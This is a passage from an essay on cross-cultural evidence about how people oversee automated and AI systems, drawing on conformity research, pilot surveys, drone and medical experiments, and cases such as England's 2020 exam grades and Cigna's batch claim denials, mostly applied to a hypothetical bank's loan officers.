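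Bond and Smith question whether "conformity" is the right word, because in some cultures people who agree in public while disagreeing in private may be showing tact. A bank officer who stays silent out of tact has still noticed the error, and the bank might learn of it by letting officers record objections privately. The experiments offer little support for that remedy. Hiding participants' answers from the group made no significant difference, but only 14 experiments hid them, and Bond and Smith could not test whether the effect depended on culture.

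In Asch's line-judging experiments, participants conformed very little when only one or two people contradicted them, but much more when three did. His results are therefore a poor guide to how the two people who must separately confirm a biometric match under Article 14(5) of the AI Act would behave. FORRT's textbook chapter *Conformity* adds that judging lines may not represent other kinds of judgment. Asch's question had an obvious answer, whereas a loan officer is often unsure, and Bond and Smith found that Americans conformed more when the lines were harder to tell apart.

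Stanley Milgram's experiments are closer to the situation of an officer whose manager says to follow the score. A researcher told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. In one version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts despite the other person's screams. Milgram originally wanted to find out whether Germans were more obedient than other nationalities, and he expected Americans to be much less obedient.

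Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram’s Experiment Today?* reports that an average of 61% of participants obeyed in the American studies and 66% in studies elsewhere, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Rates ranged from 31% to 91% within the United States and from 28% to 87.5% in other countries. A psychology textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges gives 42% for India, about 50% for Spain and about 80% for Germany and Austria. The rate was lower in India than in Germany, contrary to the expectation that people in collectivist countries would obey more.

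These figures can't be used to rank countries, because the studies differed in design. But the range within the United States is much wider than the gap between the averages, so the situation seems to matter more than the country. The bank should therefore check what happens to its own officers when they override the system before asking whether Indonesian officers are deferential.

The research on attention is less obviously connected to oversight. Henrich and colleagues describe experiments where Americans looked longer at the main object in a picture, while East Asians looked more at the background. East Asians were also worse than Americans at recognising an object when its background had changed. If this carried over to loan files, an officer who attends more to context might be better at noticing that an income figure doesn't fit the rest of the file, but worse at spotting a typo in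 a single figure. This is only a guess, but the bank could test it by planting both kinds of error.

East Asians were also more likely than Americans to explain a person's behaviour by the situation, particularly when the experiment drew attention to it. Americans tended to attribute the behaviour to the person's character even when the situation left that person little choice. Psychologists had named this tendency the "fundamental attribution error" after observing it mostly in Western participants.

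### The case that samples differ little

*Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) is the best evidence on the other side. The team tried to replicate 28 published findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Every site followed the same procedures, which other researchers had reviewed in advance.

Only 15 of the 28 findings held up by the usual statistical standard, and the typical effect fell from 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies to 0.15. Eleven findings varied significantly between samples, but mostly by small amounts, and the results depended more on which finding was tested than on where it was tested. When Klein and colleagues divided the countries into more and less WEIRD ones, they found little difference between the two groups.

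This seems to contradict Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, who responded with five other researchers in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, 2024). They have an obvious interest in the dispute, but most of their points are easy to check. Americans made up 39% of the participants. The samples came from universities and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so even participants in poorer countries tended to be well educated and used to computers. No sample resembled the San or the Hadza.

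Dividing the countries into two groups also hid differences between them. Chile was grouped with Germany and Sweden, while Costa Rica and Uruguay were in the other group. The scoring counted the American University of Sharjah, which has gold-plated pillars, as a sample from a country that is not rich.

Thirteen of the 28 findings also failed to replicate, and an effect that may not exist anywhere is unlikely to vary much between cultures. Three findings showed a statistically reliable difference between more and less WEIRD countries. At least two of those came from studies designed to look for cultural differences, which suggests that theory can help predict what will vary.

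Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also concluded from simulations that the project had little statistical power to detect cultural differences. When they reanalysed the data with better measures of culture, the estimated differences grew slightly, but the conclusions of *Many Labs 2* did not change substantially. This result fairly counts against the critics, although better measures cannot add the kinds of people that the samples left out.

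Some populations differ greatly on some tasks, even though students around the world respond similarly in many standard experiments. The bank's future officers in Jakarta will probably be graduates who use computers every day, so in that respect they are more like the participants in *Many Labs 2* than like Kalahari foragers. That is some reason to expect a well-established effect to appear among them. There would be less reason if the overseers were, say, village health workers with little schooling who check an AI's diagnoses.

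The project also gives the bank reason to worry that a finding about American overseers may not hold even for other Americans, since almost half of a set of published findings can fail when other researchers repeat the studies.

### Explanations that cite a system's internal reasons

Explainable AI is research on making AI systems' outputs understandable to people. It matters to overseers because an explanation may be all they have to judge an output by. Peters and Carman (2024) argue in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* that most such explanations are designed for Western users.

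Peters and Carman call an explanation internalist if it cites something inside the system, such as the factors that weighed most in its decision. Designers often phrase these explanations as if the system had a mind, with words such as "thinks" and "knows". Some researchers defend this on the grounds that people naturally explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. Peters and Carman reply that this is less true in collectivist cultures, where many people instead give externalist explanations, which cite roles, norms and circumstances. Asked why a nurse helped a patient, for instance, they may answer that helping patients is a nurse's job, rather than that the nurse wanted to help.

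One of Peters and Carman's examples is a learning app that recommends exercises. The internalist explanation, taken from an existing study, is "Why this exercise? Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise!" They wrote an externalist version that changes the answer to "In most Wiski users with your current level, this level matched that exercise!"

They reviewed 206 studies published between 2012 and July 2022 in which people responded to AI explanations, to find out whether the researchers had considered such differences. Only 107 of the studies reported where their participants came from, so the last two rows of the table cover only those.

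| What the studies did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tested internalist explanations | 183 of 206 | 88.8% |
| Considered explanations citing social rules, context or functions | 7 of 206 | 3.4% |
| Showed awareness that culture might limit their results | 13 of 206 | 6.3% |
| Sampled only WEIRD people | 87 of 107 | 81.3% |
| Generalised beyond the people they had studied | 75 of 107 | 70.1% |

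Of the 34 reviews of the field that Peters and Carman examined, 32 did not comment on its reliance on WEIRD participants.

The 70.1% figure for generalising too broadly partly reflects how researchers write, because the rule was strict and one unqualified sentence, such as "users prefer X", was enough to put a study in that category. By this standard, five of the nine studies with no WEIRD participants generalised too broadly, compared with 63 of the 87 with only WEIRD participants. Peters and Carman accept that a broad conclusion may turn out to be correct, but they object that the researchers gave no reason to think so. Their literature search covered only publications in English and may have missed relevant work in Chinese.

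Peters and Carman had no data on whether people in different cultures respond differently to the two kinds of explanation, and knew of no study that had tested this. Their prediction rests on research into how people explain other people's behaviour, which may not apply to machines. One study they cite found that participants from non-WEIRD countries emphasised how artificial a virtual agent was, while WEIRD participants emphasised how human it seemed. That could mean that "Wiski thinks" suits the non-WEIRD participants badly, or that they don't explain software's behaviour the way they explain a nurse's behaviour.

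A good test would also need better pairs of explanations. The second Wiski message replaces the app's opinion with evidence about other users, so people in Jakarta might prefer it simply because it gives them more information. How explanations affect overseers' decisions also matters more than which ones they prefer, because explanations can make wrong advice more harmful, as in the antidepressant experiment on the EDPS's list. The bank would need to show officers both kinds of explanation with right and wrong recommendations, and count corrective and detrimental overrides separately.

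### Countries as a proxy for culture

Most of this research treats a person's country as a measure of their culture, largely because country is easy to record. Peters and Carman did the same because the studies they reviewed seldom gave any other information about participants' culture, and they acknowledge that this ignores expatriates and mixed populations. Henrich and colleagues cite differences in thinking style between northern and southern Italians, which a national average would hide.

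The national scores can also come from people very unlike the ones in an experiment. Bond and Smith used three surveys, including one by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede that is also a standard source of scores for power distance. Hofstede analysed questionnaires that 88,000 employees of one American multinational completed between 1967 and 1973. Bond and Smith applied the resulting scores to experiments that spanned about 40 years and mostly involved students. They think mismatches like this probably made the link between culture and conformity look weaker than it is.

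Peters and Carman cite an analysis that gives some support for using countries as a measure of culture. It found that other groupings, such as ethnicity, explained almost nothing about cultural values beyond what nationality already explained. But a measure that works well for comparing averages can still predict individuals poorly. Suppose officers in one country catch 50% of a system's errors on average and officers in another catch 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in each group. If catch rates follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen officer from the second country would do better than one from the first about 36% of the time, so an employer who hired by nationality would turn away many of the better overseers.

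Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, three of whom introduced the label WEIRD, say they meant it to draw attention to psychology's narrow samples, never to serve as a scale for measuring culture. The label also does not explain differences between groups. If officers in Jakarta and Munich behaved differently, the cause might be schooling, pay or the bank's local managers, and calling one group WEIRD would not help identify which.

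Labels can also become stereotypes, as Peters and Carman warn. A head office that believes Indonesian officers will not contradict a machine might give them less authority to override it. The Jakarta office would then record few overrides, which would seem to confirm the belief.

Peters and Carman suggest asking participants individually about their nationality, ethnic background, country of residence, home language and relevant values, then checking which of these best predicts how they respond to an explanation. The bank could do something similar in a trial, if employment and privacy law allow it to collect the answers. It should also record experience and workload, since these may explain a difference that looks cultural.

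### When to carry a finding over to new overseers

Henrich and colleagues consider it reasonable to generalise from a narrow sample if there is good evidence that the finding varies little across diverse populations, or if the sample comes from near the middle of the human range. The second condition is rarely much help to an employer, because finding the middle requires comparisons across populations, and those are missing.

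A stricter version of the first condition works as a rule for oversight. An employer can apply a finding to new overseers if other researchers have replicated it, if it has appeared in widely different populations, and if at least one of those populations resembles the new overseers in ways that probably matter, such as training, task and relationship with managers. The most relevant evidence comes from comparisons of how people in several countries supervise machines. If any of the three conditions isn't met, the finding is a hypothesis for the employer to test on its own staff.

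Cognitive forcing fails at the first step because it helped people catch errors in the meal experiment but not in the heart-sound trial. The bank should therefore test it in Munich as well as in Jakarta. The prediction that people in collectivist cultures need externalist explanations also fails, because no study has tested it directly. Researchers have observed conformity in many countries, however, so the bank can plan for some officers in any office to go along with colleagues who are wrong.

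Even when a finding about Western people holds elsewhere, the size of the effect may differ, and a small difference can decide whether oversight helps. For example, a bank might use a system that is wrong in 5% of 10,000 cases. If officers in Munich catch 60% of its errors and overturn 3% of its correct answers, they fix 300 errors and add 285. If officers in Jakarta also catch 60% of the errors but overturn 4% of the correct answers, they fix 300 and add 380. Both offices would show automation bias and algorithm aversion, but checking would reduce errors only in Munich.

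## Comparing overseers from different countries

The bank would need to know how people in several countries supervise the same machine before it could predict how its Jakarta officers will check a scoring system. The closest evidence comes from aviation, because airlines around the world fly the same aircraft. The 737 MAX reviewers worried that test pilots had more experience than ordinary airline pilots. Airline pilots also differ by country in what they think of automation.

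### What pilots think of cockpit automation

Sherman, Helmreich and Merritt (1997) surveyed 5,879 airline pilots in 12 nations about cockpit automation. The differences between nations were about four times as large as the differences between airlines. The size of the national differences surprised the researchers and counted against a common view in aviation that national culture does not affect pilots in the cockpit.

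Their research group later compared more countries. Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues report in *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management* that pilots from countries with high power distance liked automation more and were more likely to use it in all circumstances. The researchers measured power distance with their own questions for pilots, such as whether juniors should question their superiors' decisions. They suggest that pilots in some cultures treat the computer as a high-status crew member whom nobody questions.

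Seventeen countries appear in both of their rankings, one for power distance and one for how much pilots like and rely on automation. The seven countries with the highest power distance also had the seven groups of pilots keenest on automation, led by Brazil, Mexico and Korea. Within those seven countries, and within the other ten, the relationship almost disappears. Swiss pilots were the least keen of all, although their power distance was in the middle of the full ranking. Filipino pilots had the highest power distance of the 17 but were sixth keenest on automation, just ahead of Malaysian pilots. The overall pattern might therefore reflect some other difference between the two groups of countries, such as how airlines train pilots or how long they have flown automated aircraft.

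The surveys also found that in almost every country, many pilots believed that fatigue did not affect them and that they made decisions as well in an emergency as at any other time. An employer can't assume that overseers in any country will report being too tired to do the job.

Other attitudes did vary by country. Pilots in Taiwan, Korea and the Philippines were the most likely to want written procedures for every situation and to think that nobody should break an organisation's rules. British, Irish and American pilots were among the least likely. Helmreich and colleagues see advantages in both attitudes. A loan officer who shares the preference for written procedures might reliably work through a checklist that includes the date of the income figure, but do less well with a fault that isn't on the checklist.

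The employer matters too. At one airline, 68% of pilots believed management would act on their safety suggestions, compared with 19% at another. Helmreich and colleagues do not say which countries the two airlines came from, so nationality may explain part of the gap.

All of this concerns what pilots said in questionnaires. None of it shows whether those who liked automation caught fewer of its errors.

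### Power distance in the cockpit

An airliner has two pilots partly so that each can check the other. This works only if the first officer, the junior of the two, is willing to tell the captain about a mistake. Writers on aviation safety have blamed high power distance for many accidents at Southeast Asian airlines, on the theory that first officers there noticed problems but said nothing or hinted at them too politely.

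In a two-page commentary, *Cockpit design and cross-cultural issues underlying failures in crew resource management*, Harris and Li (2008) put some of the responsibility on designers. They argue that modern flight decks and their standard procedures have a Western bias towards low power distance, which makes the problem worse. The designers assume that a junior colleague can contradict a senior one without much difficulty. A bank makes the same assumption if it asks a trainee to object to refusals that the branch manager has already approved. It can train the trainee to speak up, or it can change the procedure so that the trainee gives an opinion before the manager.

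It is harder to establish whether power distance causes crashes. Enomoto and Geisler (2017), in *Culture and Plane Crashes*, tested the idea on 68 countries. They imagine a first officer who weighs the benefit of correcting the captain, which may be survival, against the "psychic cost" of seeming to question a superior, which rises with power distance. They then looked for factors that predicted each country's number of accidents between 1970 and 2012.

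Countries had about five more accidents for every additional million flights, and richer countries had fewer accidents. Weather, measured as rain and snow in freezing months, made no reliable difference. Countries that scored ten points higher on power distance, a scale on which the United States scores 40 and Turkey 66, had about five more accidents over the whole period. Countries that scored higher on individualism had fewer accidents.

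But power distance added little to the prediction. The equation that included it accounted for 92.4% of the variation in accident numbers. When Enomoto and Geisler replaced power distance with a cultural score that had no detectable effect, the figure was 92.1%. The equation also adds the same number of accidents for a given power distance score whether a country had thousands of flights or millions. If deference makes each flight slightly more dangerous, that number should rise with the number of flights, so accidents per flight would have been a better measure. The accident figures included military transports and corporate jets, while the flight figures covered only air carriers.

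Income was supposed to stand for everything a poor country might lack, including good runways, maintenance and pilot training. But in Enomoto and Geisler's data, its correlation was only 0.14 with investment in airports, 0.05 with spending on airport maintenance and 0.19 with years of schooling. Some of the effect attributed to power distance may therefore be due to poor training or infrastructure. Enomoto and Geisler also cite a study of the air forces of 14 NATO members, which probably differ less in these respects. That study, too, found more accidents where power distance was higher.

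The link is plausible and has been found repeatedly, but nobody in these studies observed a first officer staying silent. The studies also concern deference to a captain, which differs from deference to a machine. Studying the latter needs a different kind of experiment.

### 360 students and a target finder

In *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues had students in three countries supervise the same automated system. They recruited 120 students each from the University of Pittsburgh, National Chengchi University in Taiwan and Özyeğin University in Turkey, all of whom had gone to school in the country they represented. In 20 minutes of training, the students learned that the automation was fairly but not perfectly reliable. They then controlled five simulated drones in two ten-minute sessions, with the drones flying twice as fast in one session as in the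 other.

Whenever a drone arrived at its destination, the student saw a blurry picture and had to decide whether it contained a particular target. An automatic target finder put a colored border around the picture. Red meant the target was probably there, yellow meant the finder was less certain, and green meant there was probably no target. With red and yellow, the finder also drew a box around the suspected target. The student could decide immediately or click a button and wait three seconds for a sharper picture. After each decision, the student learned whether it was correct.

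Red and green were right 80% of the time for all the students. Yellow was right 80% of the time for half of them and 20% of the time for the rest, so the target finder was about 80% reliable overall for the first group and 60% for the second.

| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in automation before the test (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |
| Pictures checked in high resolution | 48% | 51% | 42% |
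| Correct decisions | 82% | 80% | 76% |
| Wrongly followed the target finder after its first failure | 33% | 34% | 45% |
| Power distance score | 40 | 58 | 66 |
| Individualism score | 91 | 17 | 37 |

Among the students, trust fell as power distance rose, whereas the pilot surveys would suggest the opposite. This may be because an airline chooses its cockpit equipment and tells pilots how to use it, so questioning the computer may feel like questioning the airline. The students had no employer who had endorsed the target finder. If that is the reason, the pilots are the better guide to trust at a bank whose head office chose the scoring system.

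Individualism does not explain the results either. Of the three countries, Taiwan scored lowest on individualism and the United States highest, yet their students behaved very much alike. Chien and colleagues relied mainly on a theory that sorts cultures by where people get their sense of worth. In "dignity" cultures such as the United States, it comes from within, and people readily trust others. In "face" cultures such as Taiwan, it depends on a person's place in a stable hierarchy. In "honour" cultures such as Turkey, people have to defend it, and they are slow to trust. The theory correctly predicted who would trust automation most and least at the start. It also predicted that the Taiwanese and Turkish students would check more than the Americans, but the Turkish students checked less, and the small difference between the Taiwanese and the Americans was not statistically reliable.

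Country accounted for about 6% of the variation in accuracy, and the reliability of the target finder for about 2%. But reliability accounted for 77% of the variation in how often students agreed with a red or yellow signal, while country accounted for 0.3%, which was not statistically significant. In all three countries, students agreed far less with the target finder when it was often wrong, and this kept their accuracy from falling much.

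With the less reliable target finder, all three groups did much better than the machine's 60%. With the more reliable one, which would have scored about 80% alone, the Americans were right 84% of the time, the Taiwanese 81% and the Turkish students 78%. As in the Munich and Jakarta example, a modest difference between groups determined whether human checking improved on the machine's accuracy.

### Why low trust did not mean more checking

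In the drone experiment, the students who trusted automation least also checked it least. Less checking therefore did not indicate more trust here, although Chien and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which researchers interpreted it that way. The least trusting students agreed with the target finder about as often as the others did, but they accepted more of its false alarms and fewer of the targets it had found correctly.

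The questionnaire results partly explain this. Turkish and American students scored almost the same on questions about how well automation performs, at 3.53 and 3.58. The large gap was on questions about how automation works, where Turkish students scored 3.07 and Americans 4.02. So a low overall score did not mean that a student expected the target finder to make mistakes.

Distrust can also lead people to ignore a machine instead of examining it. Chien and colleagues think the Turkish students depended more on their own abilities. Such a student may see no reason to wait three seconds to verify a box, but must then rely on the blurry picture alone. Or perhaps the Turkish students found the task less interesting, which could have reduced both their checking and their accuracy.

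A bank that wants to know whether its officers follow the scoring system blindly would learn more by counting how often they open the income documents, and checking what they do when the score is wrong, than by surveying their trust in the system. The drone experiment gives a good reason not to rely on such a survey, even if the officers report little trust.

In all three countries, students were more likely to wrongly follow the target finder right after its first failure than over the session as a whole, which surprised the researchers.

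The main weakness of the experiment is that it recruited from only one university in each country. Özyeğin's students may differ from Pittsburgh's in how they were selected, how much they play computer games or how seriously they take psychology experiments. Women made up 95 of the 120 Turkish participants, compared with 80 in each of the other groups. Recruiting a thousand more students from the same three universities would not help, because the 6% could still be a difference between universities. This problem is separate from the usual objections to treating countries as cultures. Horowitz and Kahn avoided it by recruiting members of the public in nine countries for their aircraft experiment. The bank could avoid it by testing officers at several branches in each country.

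Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2020) tested a route planner in *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*, again with 120 participants from each of the three countries. One version highlighted conflicts on a drone's path and left the rerouting to the person. Another asked for permission to reroute but did not highlight the conflict. A third highlighted the conflict and asked for permission, so people could see why it was asking. The researchers propose that people decide whether to use automation mainly by what they can see of its reasons, and rely on trust when they can't see enough. They report that the results confirmed both this and the cultural differences they had predicted.

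If they are right, a good display, such as one showing the income figure and its date next to the refusal, should make an officer's general attitude to machines matter less, wherever the officer comes from. However, the route-planner results may not be independent evidence. The students in the target-finder experiment also worked with several versions of a route planner, so both papers may describe the same sessions.

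### AI's authority in India

Most studies of attitudes to AI come from places where many people are sceptical of it. Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022), in *Because AI is 100% right and safe*, interviewed 32 people in India and surveyed 459. In the survey, 79.2% indicated they would accept an AI's decisions. The researchers describe this as AI authority, meaning that people see an AI system as having a legitimate power to influence their actions, without adequate evidence of its capabilities.

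Authority in this sense differs from automation bias, because an officer who grants it may notice that the refusal is wrong and still feel it is not their place to overrule the system. Training that officer to find more errors would not lead to more corrections.

*Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021) offers some reasons for the attitude. Its interviewees said that many in India see public AI projects as a modern solution to old inefficiencies in how the state distributes resources, and that AI gains credibility from seeming neutral and free of human involvement. It also cites a 2019 international survey in which Indians ranked first in calling AI exciting, futuristic and mostly good for society. People may therefore accept an AI's decision partly because they expect an official to be slow or biased, which could be reasonable even if they know little about the AI.

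Neither study compared how Indians and people elsewhere respond to a wrong output. Kapania and colleagues asked users about their attitudes, and the results from the Turkish students suggest that attitudes may not predict behaviour. The 79.2% figure is a reason to test whether Indian overseers override AI systems less often, but it doesn't show that they do.

### Writers in India, Japan and the United States

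Two recent experiments recorded how people from different countries used AI suggestions, although in writing tasks rather than oversight tasks. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English on topics such as a favourite food or festival. Some of them received suggestions from the language model GPT-4o as they typed. Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions in an average task and Americans 19%. AI-written text made up 53% of the Indians' final texts and 42% of the Americans'.

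The suggestions fitted the Americans better. The model often proposed pizza or sushi for the question about food, and it proposed Christmas for the festival. Agarwal and colleagues report that Indians edited suggestions in 63.5% of tasks and Americans in 59.4%, a difference they call statistically significant. But they reached that conclusion by treating 100 resamples of their data as new observations. With only 144 Indian tasks and 116 American ones, a gap of four percentage points could easily be due to chance. Indians had also accepted more suggestions, so they had more to edit.

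The difference in reliance may have more to do with language than with attitudes to AI. English is not the first language of most Indians, and Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-native English speakers found writing suggestions more appealing. Without AI, the Indians took an average of 278 seconds per task and the Americans 232, so the Indians also had more time to save.

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) removed the language problem by letting people write in their own language. Full-time employees in Japan and the United States wrote three emails to a boss, for example to refuse a task. They wrote the first alone. For the other two, they could click a button to get an AI draft, which was direct in one case and indirect and apologetic in the other.

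Among the Japanese participants, 96.6% asked for a draft both times, compared with 64.0% of the Americans. This fits a 2025 survey that Sakai and colleagues cite, in which 50% of Americans and 28% of Japanese were more concerned than excited about AI. But the Americans who had a draft kept more of it. About 94% of the words in their final emails came from the draft in either style, compared with 90% for the Japanese with the indirect draft and 87% with the direct one. Which nationality relies more on AI therefore depends on whether reliance means asking for a draft or leaving its words unchanged. The second comparison leaves out the many Americans who did not ask for a draft both times, and they may have been the most sceptical.

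People's style changed far more when the draft did not match their culture. Japanese writers became much more direct with the direct draft, and Americans became much more apologetic with the apologetic one. Much of this happened because they edited the drafts so little. If nine tenths of an email comes from the draft, the email's style will be close to the draft's, and people who would have written very differently on their own will show the largest change.

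Relying on a draft differs from overseeing a system. The writers were using a tool to do their own work, and no draft was right or wrong in the way a loan refusal is. Someone who accepts a sentence about pizza to finish sooner has not missed an error. Some of the Americans who refused a draft did so because they wanted the email to sound genuine, which has little to do with whether they would catch a mistake. The experiments show that people in all three countries leave a lot of AI text in place. To learn about oversight, the researchers would have needed to put an error in that text, such as a wrong date for the leave request, and count how many people from each country corrected it.

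### Clinics in Pakistan, Kenya and Nigeria

Several recent experiments in Africa and South Asia, all in medicine, resemble oversight more closely because they involve professionals whose decisions others can assess.

Researchers in Pakistan ran two randomised trials, one of them with 58 licensed physicians. In that trial, physicians who used GPT-4o averaged 71% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who used conventional resources averaged 43%, according to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led it. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), which announces a talk on this research, attributes the gain to training in AI literacy. But LUMS describes a comparison between physicians with and without the model, so the model's answers may explain more of the gain than the training does.

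In the other trial, researchers planted errors in the advice given to some AI-trained physicians. KAUST reports that wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 14 percentage points "relative to unassisted physicians", but according to the abstract of *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the comparison group had error-free advice. Some of the 14-point drop may therefore reflect the lack of correct advice rather than harm from following wrong advice.

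*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at clinics run by Penda Health, a primary care company in Kenya. Clinicians with an AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but achieving this took an active effort to get them to use it. A later randomised trial covered more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. Evaluating only the decisions would have made the tool look more effective.

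The design best suited to counting overrides comes from Nigeria. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two outpatient clinics drafted a care plan for each patient, read a language model's feedback, and then revised the plan if they wished. Clinic physicians examined the same patients and judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. Researchers can therefore tell whether a health worker was right to accept or ignore the advice. If the bank already keeps its officers' first answers, it could copy the rest of the design by asking an experienced lender to assess a sample of the same files.

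None of these medical experiments compared clinicians in different countries. The Pakistani physicians' results also aren't comparable with those of the radiologists who misread mammograms, because the cases, advice and scoring were all different. The surveys of pilots suggest great enthusiasm for automation in Brazil and Mexico, but they are more than twenty years old and recorded only opinions, so they are a poor basis for predicting whether a loan officer in São Paulo would notice an outdated income figure.

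## Giving overseers authority, time and a workload they can manage

A loan officer may notice the outdated income figure and still let the carpenter's refusal stand. The officer may lack permission to grant the loan, have eighty more files to clear before closing time, or have seen a colleague punished for overruling the system. More training would not fix these problems, because they are caused by the employer or whoever built the system. But employers can keep records that show signs of each problem, and assessors can ask to see them.

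### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to find another way to produce grades. Teachers predicted each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. An algorithm then adjusted the results, largely based on the school's performance in earlier years. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to the EDPS. *Corporate Statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education* (Oldroyd, 2025), written for the UK's Covid-19 inquiry, reports that England awarded around 719,000 certificates that year for A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. An error rate of 1% would have meant more than 7,000 wrong certificates.

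The method was hardest on outliers, such as a brilliant student at a school with poor past results. Tes' *Ofqual knew GCSE and A-level results were unreliable* quotes minutes from the week before A-level results day, when Ofqual's board was "very concerned" about outliers but accepted that it had no "valid and defensible way" to deal with them in advance. The board left these cases to the appeals process. Within days of the results, a public outcry led the government and Ofqual to replace the algorithm's grades with the teachers' predictions.

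The EDPS uses the case to show what happens when overseers have no authority, writing that the External Advisory Group set up by Ofqual could not alter how the algorithm was applied. But according to the minutes of an emergency board meeting in May, published by Ofqual (2020), the board agreed that the group's chair, Mike Cresswell, and one of Ofqual's directors would make the final decisions about how the model operated. The chair therefore had real power, but an ordinary member who thought the model unfair could apparently only try to persuade him.

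Some outside experts never took part. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help Ofqual, which asked the society's nominees to sign a confidentiality agreement. Ashby and Witherspoon (2020), writing to Ofqual for the society, objected that the agreement would have silenced the nominees for five years. As they read it, the nominees could not even have discussed who had set the limit on grade inflation or whether that limit suited the task. The society had also asked whether the meetings would be minuted, so that dissenting views would become public.

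Minutes of that kind are the best record for identifying overseers who have no power. They need to show who objected, what change they asked for, who decided and why. A bank can keep the same log for its loan officers. If officers reported a fault with income figures eleven times last year and nobody changed anything or explained why, the officers have no power over the fault, regardless of the oversight policy.

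Responsibility for the grades was as divided as control over them. Ministers had cancelled the exams and could direct Ofqual to take government policy into account. According to Oldroyd, they rarely used this power but did so several times during the pandemic. Otherwise Ofqual was independent. At a House of Commons hearing, the committee's chair summed up a first impression of Ofqual's written statement as "Not me, guv". As the chair read it, Ofqual had done everything ministers asked, considered the algorithm fair, and thought the problem was that people would not accept grades without an exam.

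### Penalties for disagreeing

An officer who is allowed to override the system may still expect trouble for doing so. The EDPS notes that people hold back because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right. This fear can be rational, because an employer sees only some mistakes. If the officer overrides the system to grant the carpenter's loan and the carpenter defaults, the bank can trace the loss to the officer. But if the officer confirms a wrong refusal, the carpenter goes away and the bank never learns of the mistake.

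Suppose the officer thinks there is a 70% chance that the carpenter would repay, which is good enough for a loan under the bank's own rules. If the bank marks officers down for every override that ends in default, granting the loan carries a 30% risk of a black mark and refusing it carries none. The officer therefore has a reason to agree with the system even when confident that it is wrong.

In 2017 the police force in Durham, in the north of England, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which rated suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on whether to charge a suspect or offer them a place on a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that they frequently followed the tool, and considers this a classic case of automation bias.

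The EDPS gives no figure for how often officers disagreed with HART, and officers who agreed with it may have been swayed by the score, reached the same view on their own, or been protecting themselves. If an officer sends a high-risk suspect to rehabilitation and the suspect then hurts someone, the decision will look terrible, but if the officer charges a suspect who would have stayed out of trouble, nobody will see the mistake. To tell these explanations apart, the force would have needed each officer's own rating from before the score appeared. It would also have needed personnel records to compare what happened to officers after overrides and agreements that went equally badly.

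The EDPS proposes that when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is making the decisions and supervise it accordingly. For Durham, this would have meant checking HART's ratings as strictly as if no officer were involved in the decisions.

### Seconds for each case

In 2023, ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed refusals in batches after conventional software flagged treatments that did not match a list of accepted diagnoses. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna objected that the article misrepresented a simple tool for paying doctors faster.

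Assessors can easily detect this kind of failure from time stamps, which most systems already store. They should look at individual decisions rather than averages, however. An officer who spends twenty minutes on each of ten files and two seconds on each of the other eighty still averages more than two minutes per file. Short times are stronger evidence than long ones, because nobody can read a loan file in two seconds, but an officer can leave one open for ten minutes without reading it.

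Speed is also part of the dispute over an attack on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 children during the 2026 US-Israeli war with Iran. Palantir's AI-based Maven system helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that attribute the attack to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says no evidence shows its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November. The overall pace does not show how long anyone spent reviewing the school as a target, because many people could have been checking targets at once. Investigators would need the time stamps for that target and the age of the intelligence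 the reviewers saw.

### Missing evidence and the moral crumple zone

Having enough time helps overseers little if their instruments are wrong. *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, by the behavioural scientist Hallsworth, recounts that during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an indicator showed that a valve was closed when it was stuck open, and the operators acted on what they could see. To discover a similar failure at the bank, an assessor would need a copy of the screen as it looked when the officer made the decision, and a log of the documents the officer opened. The current file would not be enough, because someone may have corrected the income figure since then.

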